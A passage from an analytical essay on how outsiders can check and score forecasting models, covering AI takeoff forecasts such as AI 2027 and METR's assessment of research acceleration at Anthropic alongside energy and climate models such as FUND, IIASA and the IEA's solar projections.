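Of these, the *AI 2027* corrections were reported to the public least accurately. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". But 2027 had been the group's single most likely year, while the new date was a median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so comparing the two exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years.

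The AI Futures Project complained about several such articles, but acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians prominently. The name "AI 2027" also contributed to the misunderstanding. *Comments on AI 2027* had objected to the name because the forecasters' medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. In November 2025, the group added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

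### What made the critiques effective

The successful critiques showed modellers that their results conflicted with something they already believed. Even without sharing titotal's view of AI, Lifland could see that AI tools could not have slowed researchers down before the tools existed. The Chinchilla team's first two methods contradicted its third. By contrast, titotal's case against the superexponential curve relied on a standard of evidence that Lifland's group thought no AI forecast could meet, and the group became more attached to the curve.

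Critics had much less work to do when they had access to a model's code or data. titotal could run the *AI 2027* code backwards in time, while Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the data they needed from the colours of dots in a chart. The bounty was small for the weeks of work such a critique can take, but offering it committed the group in advance to treating critics as helpers.

titotal did not estimate how much the median would move once someone fixed the speed-up formula, and readers had to wait six months for the modellers to publish the answer. A critic who can run the code can also repair it and publish the new date with the critique. Readers then learn at once whether they are looking at a blemish or a reason to change their plans.

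## What outsiders need to reproduce a result

titotal found the faulty speed-up formula in *AI 2027*'s timelines model by reading its code. Critics of energy models rarely had that option. DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2012), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, reviewed twelve models that, like IIASA's, search for the best energy supply over several decades. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce the results of most of them. In their view nobody can validate such a model against later events, so other people should at least be able to read the code and data and run the model themselves.

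Pfenninger (2017) made the same complaint five years later in *Energy Scientists Must Show Their Workings*. Modellers had reasons for secrecy, including commercial confidentiality, the work of preparing files for strangers and the fear that somebody would find a mistake. By 2017 a growing number of energy researchers were publishing their code and data anyway, and many worked together through the Open Energy Modelling Initiative.

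### Five things to publish

Each part of a model lets a critic find a different kind of problem. The examples in the table come from the disputes described above.

| What the modellers publish | What a critic can find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Places where the program departs from the written method | The speed-up formula in *AI 2027*'s model |
| Input data | Values that differ from the documentation | The cheap coal plants in IIASA's input file |
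| A source for each parameter | Values borrowed from a very different setting | An elasticity from American manufacturing, applied to AI research |
| A record of judgements | Choices the modellers made after seeing results | IIASA's analysts adjusting supply and demand until they met |
| A runnable version | How far the result moves when an input changes | The starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds |

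None of these can replace another. A reader who has a runnable version of the model but no sources for its inputs can reproduce a forecast to the day without learning whether any of those inputs are reasonable.

The record of judgements is the hardest to produce afterwards, because people forget what they considered and rejected. A useful record gives the date of each choice, the alternatives, and whether the modeller already knew how the choice would affect the result. For example, the AI Futures Project admitted that Lifland had seen the simple uplift calculation before choosing inputs for the full model, so readers know to give the agreement between the two less weight.

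### A division by zero in a climate model

Some mistakes remain for years in equations that anyone can read. FUND, an integrated assessment model developed by the economists Richard Tol and David Anthoff, estimates the damage from climate change. In 2010 the US government used it, along with two other models, to calculate the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. At a discount rate of 3%, FUND's estimate was about $6, compared with around $30 from the other two models. In *Climate Damages in the FUND Model*, Ackerman and Munitz (2012) broke down FUND's damage estimate to see where the low figure came from, and found that its equation for farming could divide by zero.

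The equation assumes that some warming helps crops and that more warming hurts them. It describes this with a parabola that starts at zero and turns at an optimum warming, T_opt. The modellers scale the parabola so that it matches A, a separate estimate of the effect on farming at 3.2 °C of warming:

effect at warming T = A × (T² − 2 × T_opt × T) / (10.24 − 6.4 × T_opt)

If T_opt is 1.6, the denominator is zero. A parabola that turns at 1.6 is back at zero at 3.2, so no scaling can make it equal A there. FUND's simulations draw T_opt at random, and some draws can land close to 1.6. At 1 °C of warming, a T_opt of 1.5 gives an effect of about −3 times A. Raising T_opt from 1.59 to 1.61 changes the effect from about −34 to +35 times A, which turns a very large loss into a very large gain, or the reverse.

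Anthoff and Tol disputed the critique in a comment in the same journal. A computer drawing T_opt from a continuous range will almost never pick exactly 1.6, the value that produces a zero, so the program can run thousands of times without an error message. But values near 1.6 can still distort FUND's averages. How much they did so depends on how many runs came close to 1.6 and how the modellers handled extreme results. To find out, an outsider has to rerun the simulations, list the values of T_opt and see how the average changes without the suspicious ones. That requires the code, the input distributions and a runnable version of the model. A reader who only tried FUND's central values could easily miss the problem.

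### What sliders can test

The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI both have websites where readers can change a model's inputs and see how the result changes. The AI Futures site also keeps dated sets of inputs, so in November 2026 a reader could still open the forecast Kokotajlo had made in August. Readers can use these sites to check quickly that a published date follows from the published inputs, and to learn whether a disagreement about one input matters to the result.

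But a slider only changes a number the modellers chose to expose. Readers can't use it to replace an equation, and the page may not show which curves the modellers tried and dropped. Readers also don't get the adjustments that forecasters make afterwards. Lifland's December 2025 median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, so reproducing the model's output exactly would not reproduce his forecast.

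An interactive page can expose some structural choices. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lets readers switch between several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and see how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Takeoff modellers could similarly let users choose, for instance, whether the model assumes that better algorithms help only on larger training runs.

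### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Modellers can only publish inputs they have, and AI companies hold many of the inputs that matter most for takeoff, such as the abilities of unreleased models and how much compute goes into experiments. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there, and published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

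According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to hold about fifteen interviews and review Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

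METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

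Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, the comparison exaggerates the recent speed-up. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed.

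The unreleased models were important to this result. With public models alone, an observer could argue that the trend had stayed the same apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered that argument valid but thought the internal data ruled it out. An outsider could therefore analyse every public score correctly and still miss the change in trend.

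METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers have much less evidence for judging these claims, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

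Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a list of what limits Anthropic's progress would help a competitor decide what to work on. But the public can't recalculate the 80% figure without those details, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same files might have arrived at a different figure.

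### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa describes it, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

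The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it was flawed because it reported only which side of a line the estimate fell on, when the estimate was practically on the line. The line matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. The policy defines dramatically accelerated progress as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

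### From a doubling to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted them into an input for the AI Futures Model. They estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate.

The conversion is easy to check. If overall progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. If AI instead accounts for 80% of the added speed, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8. The table shows both calculations for METR's other figures. It also includes a 50% share because METR was more confident that AI caused a majority of the acceleration than that it caused 80%.

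| Overall acceleration | AI's part, 50% share | AI's part, 80% share | AI's part, 80% share, split linearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (index, all developers) | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (index, Anthropic only) | 1.38 | 1.67 | 1.72 |
| 2 (METR's overall judgement) | 1.41 | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| 3 (METR's high case) | 1.73 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

The choice of method hardly changes the estimate, but input values that METR considered possible put AI's contribution anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.6.

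In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November 10, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They named METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change.

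Several simple extrapolations supported the new date:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters.
- Extending a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report for themselves gives mid-2028.

None of the three accounts for automation speeding up further progress, which would make the dates earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one of the dates is wrong.

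The forecasters also filtered the AI Futures Model's simulations, keeping its existing inputs but discarding every run that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date was later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in the runs that meet both conditions.

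The filter has to discard nearly everything, because even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Such a mismatch can mean the model was wrong, METR's estimate is too high, or both, but filtering treats 1.7 as known.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7, and that METR's finding is five times as likely if this is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.96), or about 17%. If the finding is twenty times as likely, the chance rises to about 45%. The forecasters never took their model's 4% at face value, so they had reason to end up higher. But the result depends on how strong METR's evidence is, and Anthropic redacted most of what a reader would use to judge that.

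Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors, asked for corrections and admitted they had not determined why the August model was wrong.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "biological anchors" report and now works at METR, asked what a doubling of progress would imply for individual researchers. Cotra did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) sets out the calculation in three steps.

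If training compute grows no faster than before, better software has to provide all the extra growth in effective compute. For that growth to double, software must improve three times as fast if it used to contribute half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to contribute two thirds. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are so uncertain.

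Researchers also need compute for their experiments. With a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, labour has to increase by the square of the desired gain. Software progress that is two to three times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thought the necessary uplift might now be about tenfold.

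A speed-up of 10 means that a researcher does everything 10 times as fast, including reading, thinking and meetings. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way. Cotra noted that the result was surprisingly close to the average speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

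Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had been much more sceptical. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called the same idea "serial labor acceleration". A value of 4 means that Anthropic's AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI and without getting tired. Greenblatt thought 4 very unlikely, and would have radically shortened his timelines had he come to believe it. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up overall progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

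### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, whose sensitivity analysis found that the falling cost of running AI mattered most, first wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but had changed position two weeks later. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) accepts that Anthropic is speeding up, but disputes the cause and consequences of the speed-up.

One objection is that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, while superintelligence also requires AI to become excellent at other work, where data may be harder to collect. People who expect a long delay after AI research is automated can accept everything METR found without changing their view, because the findings are not evidence about how long that delay will be. The AI Futures forecast allows for some delay, since it gives a probability of only 35 to 65% to AI beating experts at nearly everything before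 2028.

Tadepalli also thinks extra experiment compute explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual experiment compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helps no more than before.

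Tadepalli expects experiment compute to be roughly as important as AI's help. The figure of 1.24 implies a somewhat smaller share for compute, 31% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (ln 1.24 / ln 2), which would leave AI at most 69% instead of METR's 80%. Against the lower estimate of 1.4, however, compute would explain 64%. How to count chips that a company bought because AI had made its researchers more productive is also debatable. METR may have seen data that would answer this, but outsiders cannot tell.

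The sharpest disagreement is about the size of the uplift. Tadepalli showed in an explainer that if AI makes Anthropic's researchers 7 times as fast, Greenblatt's model gives an overall speed-up of about 1.6, close to the AI Futures Project's 1.7. But Tadepalli then calculated that, with a sevenfold uplift, Anthropic would rather lose up to 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its AI. The 98% figure fits a rule that a team must be about 49 times as large to match people who work 7 times as fast. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

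When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same rule, a 40% cut in headcount corresponds to a speed-up of the square root of 1/0.6, or about 1.3, and the compute answer gives nearly the same number. That speed-up would make overall progress only about 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

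These figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers work for a different company, and they compared the best AI with an older model, so their answers exclude the help they already got from GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, soon after the start of the acceleration METR measured, so it is a reasonable baseline for what has changed since. People asked about giving up staff also have to consider all their work, whereas someone asked for a multiple may think of one very productive afternoon. Tadepalli wrote the explainer in eight hours instead of a week, but didn't think this fivefold gain applied to other work.

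Cotra and Tadepalli use similar arithmetic but start from different premises. Cotra accepts METR's judgement that AI is the main cause of a doubling, and concludes that researchers must be around ten times as fast. Tadepalli believes that researchers can't be anywhere near that fast, and so concludes that AI can't be the main cause. The polls of Anthropic's staff support Cotra and the OpenAI survey supports Tadepalli, but neither is good enough to settle the question. Anthropic could easily help by asking its researchers OpenAI's question, with no AI and a late-2025 model as the two alternatives.

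Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose newest Gemini models had caught up with the leaders on benchmarks even though its own research automation results looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen behind. This is suggestive, but it compares released models, and Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail on internal ones.

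### OpenAI publishes its loss record

On November 22, OpenAI took a different approach to disclosure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece of text that actually came next, p₂ is the probability for the second, and N is the number of pieces. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would score 0.69.

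overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expected further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

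Two days later, METR staff had made their own calculation from the record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. From these rates, a reader can calculate that going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

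Because the numbers are public, readers can also check two weaknesses in the calculation without relying on METR. The steep line covers only about nine months. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone equals more than three and a half years of decline at the supposedly steady early rate. Progress before 2026 was therefore uneven, and the ratio of 7.1 depends on averaging over that unevenness.

OpenAI kept the test data private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements or put another company's model on the same scale. Loss also doesn't reflect the training after pretraining, when models learn to solve problems and write useful code. These gaps matter because OpenAI proposed that companies agree on shared limits based partly on loss. By November 30, Ivanov had tested the idea on models that anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same loss,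 capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents this as a response in kind, but also sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. What companies think they can safely reveal evidently depends in part on what their competitors have revealed.

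### Auditors with full access

Some evidence will probably remain secret, but auditors can examine it on the public's behalf and catch problems that readers can't. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR also judged the survey too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

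The terms of access determine how useful such a review is. For a review in October, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers' conclusions stayed the same. The reviewers expected different terms in future. In the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment. An agreement that fixes the list of checks in advance would prevent this.

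Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill also have a reason to soften their criticism. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. The pool of qualified people is small, and one of the October reviewers, Nikola Jurkovic, had earlier helped build the *AI 2027* timelines model.

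Full access would help an auditing team catch miscounted answers and faulty code, but the 80% figure is a judgement about ambiguous evidence, and a second team might judge differently. Two teams could examine the same files separately and publish their estimates before comparing them. A single team could at least publish each member's estimate instead of describing what most of them thought.

Companies could also publish more numbers without publishing their methods. Anthropic could report its rate of algorithmic progress each quarter as a multiple of its 2024 rate, and do the same for experiment compute. Competitors would learn how fast Anthropic was progressing, which has some commercial value, but not how. Outsiders could then test Tadepalli's explanation directly.

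Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any assessment, but wants Congress to subpoena the complete version. A subpoena wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. Legislators would still need people who could interpret what they received, and would have to decide how much of it to make public.

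## Comparing models with what happened

Someone who can't inspect a company's data can still wait and compare a forecast with events. A match is limited evidence for the model, though, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Suppose a modeller expects training compute to grow fourfold in a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute actually grows sixfold and software efficiency twofold, effective compute still grows twelvefold, and the forecast is correct even though both inputs were wrong. A policymaker who used the model to predict the effects of a chip shortage would then overestimate growth in effective compute, because the model overstates software progress.

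A good model can also produce a wrong forecast. If an earthquake halts chip production, a model with the right equations will get the date of takeoff wrong. The fair test is to rerun the model with the actual chip supply. Probabilistic forecasts are even harder to refute, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

### Headlines, intermediate quantities and mechanisms

In the example, the twelvefold growth in effective compute is the headline. The fourfold and threefold growth rates are intermediate quantities, and a critic who scores them separately finds both errors. The mechanism is the rule that multiplies those two rates to get the headline. A critic could score it by testing whether a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. The rule could fail that test even if all three numbers were right.

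Scott Alexander scored the intermediate quantities in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, in a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy. But Cotra assumed that software efficiency would grow by 30% a year, based mostly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, and it grew by about 200% a year. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. A critic who scored only the headline forecast would have learned that Cotra's median of 2050 looked late, but not which input to fix.

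Epoch AI's study of acceleration is an example of scoring a mechanism. It compared eight curves by how well they predicted the following six months of results. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well. The results are therefore evidence against a single steady trend, but they don't show whether progress sped up once or will keep speeding up, which is what a takeoff forecaster most needs to know.

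### Energy forecasts with good totals and bad parts

In 1992, Schrattenholzer compared the 1981 IIASA scenarios with other forecasters' projections. When his regional figures for 2020 are added up, the low scenario's total energy use is only 5% above the forecasters' median. The high scenario's total is 56% above it, although the IIASA team had expected an even chance that demand would end up between the two scenarios.

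The low scenario's largest error was in nuclear power. Its nuclear projection for 2020 was at least three times the 1992 median, although its projections had been reasonably accurate during the 1980s. Anyone who checked these projections in 1990 would have found little wrong, because the growth that the modellers had extrapolated had not yet stopped.

The accurate projection of total energy is evidence for the team's assumptions about demand, which the modellers had lowered until supply could meet it. It provides little support for MESSAGE, the model used to choose the fuels. The comparison is also limited because Schrattenholzer had been on the IIASA team, and for the years after 1990 he could only compare the projections with other forecasts.

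Schrattenholzer also scored a rival projection. In 1988, José Goldemberg and colleagues, who had criticized the IIASA scenarios, published a base case in which the world used 7.9 billion tonnes of oil equivalent in 2020, less than the 8.3 billion it actually used in 1990. Schrattenholzer considered their scenario normative, meaning that it described a desirable future rather than a likely one, and thought it should be judged by its own goal. That is fair only if modellers declare the purpose in advance, because otherwise they could excuse any failed projection by calling it normative.

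The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, reviews its own projections. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) has the same pattern of good totals and bad parts:

| Projection | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Electricity from coal | 48.8% | 98% |
| Electricity from gas | 19.8% | 8% |
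| Electricity from wind | 29.4% | 16% |
| Electricity from solar | 46.2% | 20% |

In the EIA's model, supply has to equal demand, so overestimating coal means underestimating something else. The errors for coal and solar are similar as percentages, but the coal error averaged 513 billion kilowatt-hours and the solar error 38 billion, so the choice of unit can greatly change a model's score.

Part of the error comes from the design of the main projection, which assumes that current laws stay the same and that tax credits expire on schedule. This seemingly neutral assumption amounts to a forecast that Congress will let the credits expire, but Congress repeatedly extended those for wind and solar power. The EIA also publishes alternative cases, but their range was sometimes too narrow. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), in some years gas production exceeded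 even the projection that assumed unusually plentiful oil and gas.

### Cautious forecasts of solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made a similar mistake in its projections of global solar power. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a study of the agency's annual outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The study found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but even the most ambitious scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth.

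*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Koomey, discusses a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that shows how this happened. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest solar installations, then projected that annual installations would stay at about that level.

If installations grow by 25% a year, a projection that holds them flat is 20% too low after one year, 67% too low after five and 89% too low after ten. Because the agency restarted from current data each year, its newest outlook never looked far off. Comparing the assumed growth rate with actual growth would have exposed the problem much sooner than checking the forecast for the next year.

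It was reasonable to expect a slowdown. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that the literature generally assumed one because sunshine is intermittent and storage was difficult. The paper instead extrapolated rapid growth in production and published a price forecast up to 2025 with error ranges. It used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half.

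Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that most energy-economy models had overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how quickly people would adopt them. They used forecasting methods that researchers had tested on past data for more than 50 technologies. In such tests, researchers forecast from an earlier year using only the data available then, and use the size of the errors to decide how uncertain a new forecast should be. Way and colleagues concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars, even before counting climate damage. Their method is easier to check than a guess about future costs, though technologies with long price records may be more successful than average.

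A newer comparison suggests that the bias persists. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) examines scenarios in the UN climate panel's database. For solar power, 85% of the scenarios' costs are above the paper's median forecast, while those for wind agree with it fairly well. This compares forecasts with other forecasts, but the paper also compares the scenarios with real data. Most scenarios had less solar and wind capacity in 2020 than the world had built.

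The IEA still publishes a scenario in which annual solar additions stay flat. pv magazine reports that the agency's 2025 outlook has them averaging 540 gigawatts a year up to 2035 if governments keep to existing policies. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts renewable additions in 2025 at 800 gigawatts, more than three quarters of them solar, so solar additions had already passed 600 gigawatts. The agency could be right this time, since grid limits could slow additions. Its record justifies asking for evidence of a slowdown, but doesn't prove that none will come.

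The IIASA team forecast too much nuclear power, and the IEA was too cautious about solar. Cautious errors tend to last longer because a low number looks responsible, so few people ask what supports it. Cotra also rounded software progress down. Whether a number is cautious depends on who uses it. A low solar forecast is cautious for someone building a panel factory but risky for someone building a gas plant that has to pay for itself over forty years. Similarly, a late date for AI takeoff is a cautious assumption for an investor but a risky one for a safety regulator.

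### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They scored each of 15 numerical predictions by pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Combining the scores by category, they found that reality had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

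They combined categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and they were more interested in what AI can do with it. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The choice is defensible, but it matters when the grade becomes a date. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has takeoff running through 2027. Stretching it by each pace gives:

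| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | mid-2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved their 65% case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This method assumes that a scenario that overestimated the speed of progress before takeoff will overestimate it by the same factor during takeoff. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a huge jump, and that getting the first right doesn't support the second.

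The blog's own objection concerned how much AI speeds up AI software research, which it considered the most important part of the forecast. The authors had scored this at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario had started from too high an estimate, but that the rate of improvement was similar to what they had expected. Suppose the scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5, and it actually rises from 1.1 to 1.3. There has been no progress measured from the scenario's starting point, but all the expected progress has happened measured from the true one. Lifland instead explained the figure as progress 17% slower than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%, so readers were left unsure how to interpret the score.

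In February, the scenario got its worst grade on AI's contribution to the pace of progress. By November, Lifland and colleagues had used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate holds up, the grade was by then one of the scenario's best.

The mistaken graph that titotal found also affected the grading. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the *AI 2027* timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Whether the forecast looked accurate therefore depended on which curve the graders used.

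Some of the verbal predictions were too vague to grade well. In comments to the AI Futures Project on the grading, one reader asked what "frequently" updated models meant. Another objected that the project had treated companies' safety classifications as a sign that AI was on track to help make bioweapons. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter protections, which is much weaker evidence.

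### Most forecasters were too slow

*AI 2027* somewhat overestimated the overall pace of AI progress, but most other forecasts underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

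| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
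| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd attributes his errors partly to caution. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the old one, but the faster trend continued.

These results shouldn't count as many separate failures, because one unexpected acceleration would make all the forecasts too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. He scored people, most of whom had published no equations, so his results are evidence about whose judgement to trust, but not about whether a compute-centric model has the right structure.

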